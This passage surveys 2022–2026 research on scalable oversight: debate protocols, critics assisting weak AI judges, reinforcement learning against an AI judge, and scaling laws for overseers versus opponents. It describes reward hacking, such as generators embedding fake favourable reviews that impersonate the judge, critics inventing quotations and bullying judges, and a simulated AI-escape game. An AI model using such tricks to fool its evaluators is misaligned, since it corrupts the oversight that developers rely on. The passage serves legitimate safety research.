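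In one gpt-oss case, the critic found a real bug, but the judge still accepted the program with 99% confidence. The program takes a number n and has to print how many points to block on a grid. It starts with m = 1, doubles m while m is less than n, and prints 4 · m. The critic said the program would fail for n = 0, where the right answer is 1. Checking this takes one step. Because 1 is not less than 0, m stays at 1 and the program prints 4. The judge instead wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, which the program does not have.

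The critic was also partly wrong, because it said the program would print 0. But a judge able to run the code on the critic's input would have seen immediately that the output was wrong. The judge's inability to run code also makes false criticism more dangerous. Critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of coding debates, often after tracing the code incorrectly. The rate was under 2% in puzzle debates, where the examples make it easier to refute an invented rule.

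The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the paper suggests. In both of its detailed examples of success, the critic endorsed the wrong answer. In one, a program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. With three nodes the smallest possible sum is 5, but the program accepted s = 3. The critic identified this kind of error in its written reasoning, then defended the program anyway because its instructions were not to change position. The judge constructed the failing input itself.

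Such independence seems to be unusual. A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared the judge's verdicts when the critic was right and when it was wrong. In the successful Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers now suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge "rubber stamping" a better classifier. The two conditions also failed in the same two of the five pairings, so these results can't show that both are necessary.

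The update added three pairings on mathematics, and in two of them the judge did better with debate than with only the proposer's defense. With gpt-oss as the judge, debate raised macro-F1 from 0.682 to 0.746. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the critic only offset the harm from the proposer's defense. Across all eight pairings, adding the critic's opening to the answer alone raised macro-F1 by at least 6.8 points in four and by no more than 2.3 in the others.

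A judge may be too weak to follow a debate between stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point, which the judge can verify without deciding who argued better.

### How far the results reach

The size of the Qwen result depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and look for a failing input, and the judge sometimes invented one. In one debate, it rejected a correct program that the critic had approved, citing a bug that the preceding line of code ruled out. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, and the benefit of debate fell to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this the more robust estimate.

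A commenter on the update raised a different worry, that macro-F1 can favor a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy rose by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code. They also reported that Youden's J, the same measure as Rad and colleagues' J, rose by 26 to 29 points in these pairings, so guessing can't explain the gains.

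The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree is a grading aid, and that scalable oversight needs tests with opponents trying to win. That description is fair, but a grading aid is what a developer would give to someone rating answers. The aid can also be short, since in the successful pairings, verdicts after the critic's opening matched those after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On code, adding a second model that defended its own answer did not significantly help the larger Qwen pairing's judge, which suggests that the benefit came from independent checking and not just from more text.

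Programs and puzzles suit this method because a single input or grid cell can prove an answer wrong. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that it would work for research plans or other answers that can't be disproved this way. The answers they tested came from models that had never trained against the judge or the critic. Such training could raise the false-acceptance rates they measured, as in the selection example.

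## Reinforcement learning against an AI judge, with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments that add the training pressure missing from those tests. They trained a model for many steps to persuade an AI judge, with and without a critic, and tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. This is the closest test so far of whether assistance keeps working while a model trains against it, although no people took part.

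The model had to solve mathematics problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same model as the generator, with a different prompt.
3. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
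4. The generator earns the share of votes in its favor, and the critic earns the rest.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model in both roles.

The policy, the model being trained, was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out evaluation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. At the start, then, the critic had no obvious advantage over the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that untrained critics help only when they classify answers better than the judge does, so any benefit would have to develop during training.

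The baseline had no critic and rewarded the generator with the judge's votes alone. A third kind of run replaced the judge with an answer checker, to show how well the generator could perform when trained with a reliable reward. In all the other main runs, the researchers used the known answers only to measure results.

### A measure that catches both kinds of mistake

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. The MCC measures how closely the judge's verdicts agree with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

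MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP counts correct answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN correct answers rejected.

The invented numbers below show why this suits an experiment with a critic. Each judge sees 70 correct and 30 wrong answers.

| | Judge before training | Judge fooled by the generator | Judge fooled by the critic |
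|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 | 68 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 89% | 22% |
| False-acceptance rate | 30% | 70% | 7% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The last judge has the lowest false-acceptance rate, but it also rejects most of the correct answers, so that rate alone is misleading. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls in both cases where the judge is fooled.

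The MCC is closely related to J, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers:

MCC = J · √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

where p is the share of answers that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts. It can therefore change just because the policy becomes more accurate. But this effect is small in the range that matters here. If a judge keeps accepting 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones while accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, its MCC moves only from 0.62 to 0.60.

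### Training without a critic

In the baseline, the judge voted for the generator more and more often, while its MCC fell steadily. The generator's accuracy rose briefly, then declined. Kenton and colleagues don't report the false-acceptance rate, but these trends imply that it rose. With fewer correct answers to accept, the judge could approve more answers only by accepting a larger share of the correct ones, the wrong ones or both. If it had accepted a larger share of only the correct ones, it would have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but it became worse.

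The generator's main trick was to add commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such commentary, and nearly all did by the time it was 60% complete. The generator also learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

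One late solution was to a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch, so it counted only the 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of leftovers among the first seven letters. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some or all of the leftovers have been typed. A set of k leftovers therefore allows k + 2 orders, and the total over all 128 sets is 704.

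The generator wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, but this run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer, without noticing that it had put letter 9 last and the generator had put it first.

Two simpler attempts to help the judge made things worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, much as people usually do in RLHF. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it did the baseline judge, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and eventually fell faster, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

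### Training with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and did not then decline. The peaks were 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% with the critic and 77.30% for training on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap between judge-based training and training on true answers.

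The recovered share is less precise than it looks. The baseline figure pools three runs, the critic figure pools four, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If the peak with the critic were 73.7%, the bottom of the reported interval, the recovered share would be 23%. The interval is also too narrow, because the analysis treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

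The fact that accuracy lasted matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer without known answers would probably train the baseline past its peak and end up with a model below 72.6% accuracy. With the critic, stopping late lowered accuracy only slightly.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. Runs with a critic used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. The researchers don't report a baseline run with the same slowdown. Such a run would presumably have stayed stable longer too, though slower training alone doesn't readily explain why the runs with a critic peaked higher. The researchers also tested generators and critics from different stages of training against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the generator after about 40%,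 which suggests that the plateau wasn't just a slower version of the baseline's rise.

The critic's best responses gave the judge one specific claim to check. In one problem, the generator had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers. It found the borderline case where an equation could start to have three real solutions, assumed that this case occurred, and answered about 15.86. The critic replied in a few sentences that the equation has only one real solution in the borderline case, so no three numbers could produce that value. The critic was right, since the actual minimum is about 15.97, and the judge rejected the solution.

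The critic became less helpful as training continued. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Instead, it pointed out skipped steps, some of which were real gaps, and complained about ambiguities such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. Most runs used a prompt with instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Another prompt had instructions to present the strongest case against the solution. The critic behaved the same way with both prompts because it received more reward whenever the judge voted against the generator.

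### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic still slowed the judge's decline, but less than before. Letting the generator rebut the critique had made no difference with the stronger judge, but it helped the weaker one further. Final accuracy came close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic and no rebuttal.

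This is the experiment's best evidence that more assistance can make up for a weaker evaluator. But the debates also became more hostile. The critic invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The generator replied in the same style and made accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. Slower training may again have contributed to the result, because with three turns only a third of each batch trained the generator's first solution.

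The researchers also told the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With or without a critic, training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary prompt. In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers told both the generator and the critic to mislead. The generator again learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept accepting its claims.

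This is probably because the judge still accepted correct solutions more readily than wrong ones, so the model got more reward for being right than for following the prompt. An instruction is easier to remove through training than a goal the model learned in earlier training, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test.

### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

All successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for writing more. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor long responses. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

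The collapse happens because reinforcement learning needs some solutions to get more reward than others. If the critic can persuade the judge to reject any solution, correct solutions get as little reward as wrong ones, and training doesn't steer the generator toward them. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, whereas the generator has to prepare for any objection the critic might raise.

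In the post, the team compares the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. Only the generator's first solution is kept when the model is deployed, so a dishonest critic is acceptable if it makes those solutions better. But the researchers admit that the critic fell short of this ideal and used a lot of superficial persuasion. A subtle error can also take more words to explain than the 150-word limit allows.

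A critic rewarded for accuracy might behave better. To test whether the model could fill that role, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

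### Spurious objections in a similar experiment

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and critic on competition mathematics in much the same way, using Qwen3-30B, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic won with spurious objections. In the four-turn version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, which the critic attacked in harsh, emotive language as incomplete or insufficient as proofs. Sometimes the critic agreed with a solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply.

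The generator's accuracy still kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracy of a generator trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. The third judge in the table above shows how this can happen. It accepts only 29% of correct answers but 7% of wrong ones, so a generator is still rewarded more often for being right. This incentive disappears only if the critic wins almost every time, as in Kenton's unrestricted runs.

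Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Using such easy problems probably did encourage the critic to bluff. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that names only real faults wins at most 5% of the time, and it can win more often only by convincing the judge that correct solutions are wrong. But Kenton and colleagues' own critics also exploited the judge when the length of their critiques was unlimited, even on harder problems with plenty of real errors to find.

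Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, deserved or not, and speaks last. Both conditions also held in Kenton's main runs, where the judge did well, so they can't explain the difference between the two experiments, even if they make exploitation possible.

Length and the strength of the judge are more plausible explanations. A limit of 768 tokens allows well over 500 words, several times what Kenton's critics could write. Weaker judges were easier to bully in both experiments, and Wells and colleagues saw the bullying develop more slowly when the judge was as strong as the debaters. Nobody has varied length, judge and speaking order one at a time. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because Wells and colleagues show results from only one random seed.

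### Selecting the best answers instead of training

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) wanted a cheaper way to study debate before committing to a training run. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, they sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost roughly $500. A weaker model then acted as judge and scored the results.

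From these scores they calculated what would happen if the generator submitted the highest-scoring of n solutions. If the pool has N solutions and k is a solution's rank, with the best ranked N, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For the best of 50 solutions, this is 2% when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10. The same method can select the critiques that damage a solution most, so the researchers could strengthen either player separately.

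On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. With a critic, selection raised accuracy instead, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. A critic also reduced exploitation of the judge on formal proofs in the language Lean, but adding a rebuttal made the results worse. On ARC-AGI visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic. Debate also did better on programming and puzzles than giving the generator a comparable amount of extra thinking, so the gains didn't come only from more text.

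Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. A follow-up in the comments suggests that extra critiques helped mainly by averaging out noise in the judge's score. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems by giving a specific input that would make the program fail. In the team's example, a token starts at the center of a tree and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the expected number of moves until the token has visited every point. An ordinary critique didn't identify a case where the program's formula was wrong. The most effective critique gave the case of a center with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6 moves but the right answer,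 according to the critique, was 4. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct.

The verdict was right, but the critique's figure was wrong. The first move reaches one neighbor. After that, each trip back to the center and out again takes two moves and has a one-in-two chance of reaching the other neighbor, so the expected total is 1 + 2 · 2 = 5. The chosen input does expose the faulty program, but the judge accepted a false reason for rejecting it. The same kind of arithmetic error could just as easily lead the judge to reject a correct program.

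### Why a fixed critic may stop working

The Arcadia result seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which critics that weren't trained did no better than having no critic, or did worse, but the two methods apply different kinds of pressure. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives to a question, while a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others, as Kenton's baseline did when it learned to impersonate the judge.

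Such tricks seem to generalize more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practiced, while the model trained to persuade the judge lost less of its reward. This may be because the same weakness in the judge can be exploited on many questions, but each problem requires different mathematics. Even a few exploitable questions could teach a model to mislead its judge on many others.

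*RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, tests a fixed critic more directly. The critic names one likely fault in an output, such as a factual error in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external tool checks the claim. The critic is rewarded only if the fault is real, and the generator is rewarded if the critic fails to find one.

| Programming runs | Fixed critic | Critic trained with the generator |
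|---|---|---|
| Share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error, at the start | 42.3% | Similar |
| After three rounds | 33.9% | Above 39% |
| Final accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark | 92.1% | 93.3% |

The fixed critic began to repeat small variations of its earlier tests, and the generator learned to pass them without fixing its bugs. The generator trained with the adaptive critic was more accurate, yet its critic still found errors more often, so fewer remaining bugs probably don't explain the fixed critic's falling detection rate.

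On biographies, a developer who measured only factual precision, the share of stated facts that were correct, would have preferred the generator trained with the fixed critic. Its precision was slightly higher, at 82.5% compared with 81.7% with the trained critic, but it achieved this by stating fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before any training.

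These results support Kenton's decision to train the critic along with the generator. They also suggest that a critic can be trained without learning to bluff. In *RLAC*, the critic gets a reward for an objection only if the tool confirms it, so emphatic language doesn't help. When the researchers replaced the tool's verdicts on biographies with random ones, precision fell below that of the untrained model. The method therefore replaces judging the whole output with checking one claim, and works only where something can check that claim reliably.

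Prover-estimator debate, described in the theoretical section, also aims to stop players from winning with arguments that nobody can check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters to debate this way, but the players settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. They attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. The limited ability of such small models is an equally good explanation, since the untrained estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability and the questions were about passages thousands of words long.

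### From an AI judge to human evaluators

Kenton's team expects the judge to remain an AI. They argue in their post that human judgments are too slow for tasks in which a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. People would instead design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. On this view, the experiment is a small version of how models would actually be trained. People would still have to notice when a judge has gone wrong, which is difficult without known answers.

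Some failures would still be visible in the reward figures, such as a critic that wins on almost every problem. But a moderate rise in rejections could come from a critic that is better at finding errors or one that is more manipulative. Kenton and colleagues could check that their word limits worked because they knew the correct answers. Someone setting such a limit for research reports would need trusted experts to grade a sample.

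Several of the results would probably change if people judged the debates. Few people would be fooled by a solution that contains its own favorable review, at least after seeing a few, whereas the frozen judge could not learn from experience. People may be more vulnerable to other things, such as a plausible argument that takes an hour to check. The eight votes per solution are also no substitute for a panel of people, because averaging them reduces the judge's random variation but not the systematic mistakes that all eight share.

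A developer using human verdicts would also need a reward model, and the policy and the critic could exploit that model's errors too. Kenton's experiment had no reward model because its judge scored every solution directly.

A critic trained against human evaluators would have the same incentive to invent faults. Critics misled AI judges through length, confidence and emphasis, and human evaluators also tend to trust long, assertive answers. Reviewers working with CriticGPT removed some of the problems it invented, but CriticGPT wasn't trained against those reviewers. No one has tested how well people would resist a critic that was trained against them, or whether it would still help them catch a trained generator's errors.

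## Comparisons across model strength

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of only one size, but developers regularly replace their models with stronger ones. Arcadia Alignment began working on debate because it was concerned that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. But a stronger model can also be a better critic, so the outcome depends on whether models improve faster at persuading or at criticizing.

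### Size, training pressure and capability gap

A model's errors can become harder to catch when the model gets larger, when training pushes it harder toward approval (training pressure), or when the difference in ability between it and its evaluator (the capability gap) widens. A larger model, with more parameters or more pretraining, makes different mistakes even if nobody has trained it for approval, because it avoids many of the simple ones. Wen and colleagues varied only training pressure when they compared the same models before and after RLHF. The capability gap widens when the model gets stronger, but also when the evaluator gets weaker, as in Kenton's runs with a weakened judge.

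In practice, these changes tend to happen together. A developer who moves to a larger policy but keeps the same evaluator also widens the gap between the two, and the larger policy may learn to exploit the evaluator in fewer training steps.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce training pressure by stopping early and narrow the gap with a better judge, but the effects of size are harder to avoid without giving up the stronger model.

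### OpenAI's results from 2022 and 2024

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing strength. They trained each model both to write summaries and to criticize them, so a critic had the same knowledge as a writer of the same strength. They then paired critics and writers of different strengths, and labelers judged whether the critiques were helpful.

Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder for a given critic to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing a given writer's summaries. The second effect was larger, so stronger models were better at finding faults in their own summaries than weaker models were in theirs.

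Labelers found some fault in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. The stronger models may have made fewer errors, so the researchers also looked only at summaries in which a labeler had found a fault. Both trends remained. But this filter removes the errors that labelers missed. In the separate experiment where critiques helped people find planted flaws, all the critiques came from the best model, so that experiment can't show how the benefit to people changes with the critic's strength.

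Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the favorable trend was fundamental. The trend was less consistent on synthetic tasks such as addition and logic puzzles, and they warned that it might disappear if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their models had only imitated human examples, and imitation doesn't select for errors that labelers miss or for objections that labelers wrongly believe.

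The researchers also found that a model can sometimes tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this gap, they selected the better of two summaries using either the model's own estimate of whether each had a flaw or the most serious valid fault it could name. The model's estimate gave better selections, and its advantage was about the same for weak and strong models. Stronger critics explained more faults, but they didn't close the gap between what they could detect and what they could explain. Part of that gap may not come from faults the model recognized but couldn't explain, since it could also use clues such as writing style to guess which summaries were poor.

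In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared training a critic with making it larger. They trained critics of several sizes from the GPT-4 family and measured how often each missed bugs that contractors had planted in code. Larger critics missed fewer bugs, and so did critics trained with CriticGPT's method. The researchers estimated, by "naive extrapolation", that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pretraining compute to match the trained critic.

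This estimate suggests that developers can improve critics considerably without waiting for larger models. However, it applies only to bugs that people planted, which didn't become subtler as the models grew. The comparison therefore measures how fast critics improve, but not how fast a policy's errors become harder to find.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models are far weaker than those of 2026.

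### Fifteen models checking one another's answers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, reports less favorable results. The study had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models check the solutions. A checker saw the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. None of the models trained against the checkers, so the study varies model size and capability gap without training pressure.

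Checkers were much worse at catching stronger models' errors. In the mathematics example cited earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared rejection rates only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger models' errors didn't seem harder to catch just because they came from different problems.

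The checker and the stronger solver in this example are both Qwen models, so they may make similar mistakes. But that can't explain most of the pattern, which also appeared with nearly all the checkers and in all three subjects. According to an AI judge that classified the errors, weaker models more often made surface-level mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

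A rise from 32% to 83% in the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts doesn't necessarily mean that more of them get through. If the weaker model is wrong on 50 of 100 problems, the checker accepts 16 wrong solutions. It accepts fewer from the stronger model if that model is wrong on 19 problems or fewer.

Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. On hard mathematics problems, however, checking leveled off at a balanced accuracy of around 65% (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected). On hard problems in the other two subjects, stronger models were barely better at checking than weaker ones.

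The researchers also used checkers as filters, discarding every solution a checker rejected. GPT-4o was a better filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in many cases, but its advantage shrank as the solvers got stronger. With strong solvers, neither filter raised the share of correct solutions by more than about ten percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a checker much stronger than the solvers might do better.

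These results agree with Saunders and colleagues that stronger models' errors are harder to expose, but differ on whether a better critic makes up for this. Task difficulty may explain much of the difference. Saunders and colleagues' task, summarizing a short passage, is not very hard and leaves more room for a critic to improve, whereas a critic that can't tell that a difficult solution is wrong has nothing useful to show an evaluator. The checkers here also had to decide whether there was an error, while Saunders and colleagues' critics always had to name a fault and received credit if a labeler found it helpful.

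### Ratings for overseers and opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both sides on one scale. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

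Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points lower than the other side has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

The researchers tested up to 14 models in each game, with every model playing both roles. They fitted two ratings per model to the win rates, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They then plotted these ratings against general ability and fitted lines, with flat sections where the data supported them. A flat section represents models too weak to play the game or so strong that further ability no longer helps.

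The slope of a line is the number of points of skill in the game that a model gains for each point of general ability. Suppose the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the opponent's is 1.5. If both models gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer gains 50 points in the game and the opponent gains 150, so the overseer falls 100 points further behind.

Chatbot Arena ratings, which are also on an Elo scale, served as the measure of general ability. Because these ratings are based on people's votes, a model could raise its rating partly by becoming more convincing.

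| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's estimated chance at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Hidden code flaws | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Simulated AI escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In the debate game, the overseer is a judge who must pick the right side, and the debaters are its opponents. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters didn't win more often against the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters argue against each other, so greater skill helps the honest side as well as the dishonest one. The pattern appeared on three of four question sets, though each set had only 20 questions.

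In the code game, the opponent had to write a program with a hidden flaw, and the overseer had to say whether the program contained one. The opponent gained much more from general ability than the overseer did. But the opponent also lost whenever it failed to produce a flaw that worked, and stronger models produced working flaws more often. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models, so the opponent's larger gain may not mean that models learn to hide flaws faster than they learn to find them.

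This qualification seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models' wrong solutions are harder to catch. One likely explanation is that those solutions contained natural mistakes. A model trying to be right avoids the errors it can recognize, and a stronger model recognizes more of them, so its remaining errors are subtler. A model told to insert a flaw doesn't screen out errors in this way. Engels and colleagues also say that the flaws were often obvious to people, so the game is a poor guide to how well people would catch subtler ones.

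### What the 400-point estimates mean

The 9% chance calculated above applies to an overseer 400 points behind in the game itself. The estimates in the table are for an overseer 400 points behind in general ability, which can correspond to a much smaller or larger difference in the game. In a single game, a 51.7% chance would put the overseer about 12 points ahead, and 10.0% would put it about 382 points behind.

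The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random overseer almost never wins.

The estimates also allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

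P(success) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and an overseer has a 400-point lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If the opponent's general ability is 400 points higher than the overseer's, oversight in a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points each, each step has a 76% chance, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues reported the chance of success for the best number of steps. If the opponent has the advantage at equal general ability, a single step is best.

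All four estimates extend beyond the models the researchers tested. Those models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of only 274 points. Even the strongest opponents in the code game didn't win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate therefore assumes that the fitted lines continue in the same direction well past the data.

For an unaided human evaluator, only the opponent's slope matters, because people don't become better evaluators when a stronger model comes out. If the results carried over to people, stronger debaters would not make their judgments worse, but stronger opponents in the code game would get past them more often. AI help would have to compensate for that. Whether it could may depend on the evaluator's own ability, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability.

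### Evidence from people checking answers

The closest human evidence comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams, geography and science. They separated the effect of "scaling up" (more parameters, data and computation) from that of "shaping up" (which includes training on instructions and human feedback). Nine models came in matched pairs, one with shaping and one without.

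The researchers sorted responses into correct, wrong and "avoidant", meaning that the model refused or failed to give an answer. Larger models gave more correct answers and fewer avoidant responses, but they didn't give fewer wrong answers. Shaped models avoided answering much less often than unshaped ones and gave many more wrong answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure for approval, because some models, such as BLOOM, were shaped by training on examples of many tasks, without human ratings.

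A model that answers wrongly instead of avoiding questions can mislead more people, even if its wrong answers are no more convincing. Suppose a weaker model fails on 40 of 100 questions, avoiding 30 and answering 10 wrongly. If people accept 30% of wrong answers, they accept three. A stronger model might fail on 30 questions but avoid only three of them, giving 27 wrong answers. At the same rate, people would accept about eight.

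In a separate part of the study, people recruited online judged whether models' answers were correct. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. In the other areas, they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported these mistakes by question difficulty rather than model size, so their main results don't show whether people accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong answers.

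As of early December 2026, there appears to be no newer study in which people check answers from policies of several strengths, with or without AI help.

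## How to measure whether evaluator error grows faster than assistance improves

A direct test would vary the strength of the policy, the reward it trains on, and whether evaluators have help, all in one experiment. People would judge the outputs, and the researchers would know which ones are correct.

### A grid of conditions

The policies should come from one model family, so that they differ in little besides strength. The researchers could measure a change with two strengths, but they would need three to see whether it was steady. They would prepare four versions of each policy. One would get no training for approval. The other three would be trained by reinforcement learning, each with a different reward: the approval of unaided evaluators, the approval of evaluators who have a critic, or known correctness. People would then judge every version with and without the critic, giving 3 ×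 4 × 2 = 24 conditions.

| Version of the policy | Judged without help | Judged with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| No training for approval | How often people accept ordinary errors | How much a critic helps with ordinary errors |
| Trained on unassisted approval | How much this training raises false acceptance | Whether a critic exposes errors that unaided people miss |
| Trained on assisted approval | Whether errors that get past people with a critic also get past people alone | Whether the critic still helps after a policy has trained against it |
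| Trained on correctness | How much reinforcement learning raises false acceptance whatever it rewards | How much a critic helps with errors that no evaluator selected |

Wen and colleagues filled three of the four cells in the left-hand column, at one strength per task. Saunders and colleagues filled the top right cell. McAleese and colleagues nearly filled the cell below it. Their answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI trains on human ratings, but they had no answers from before that training for comparison. No study with human evaluators has filled the third row, which matters most to a developer who wants to use critics in training.

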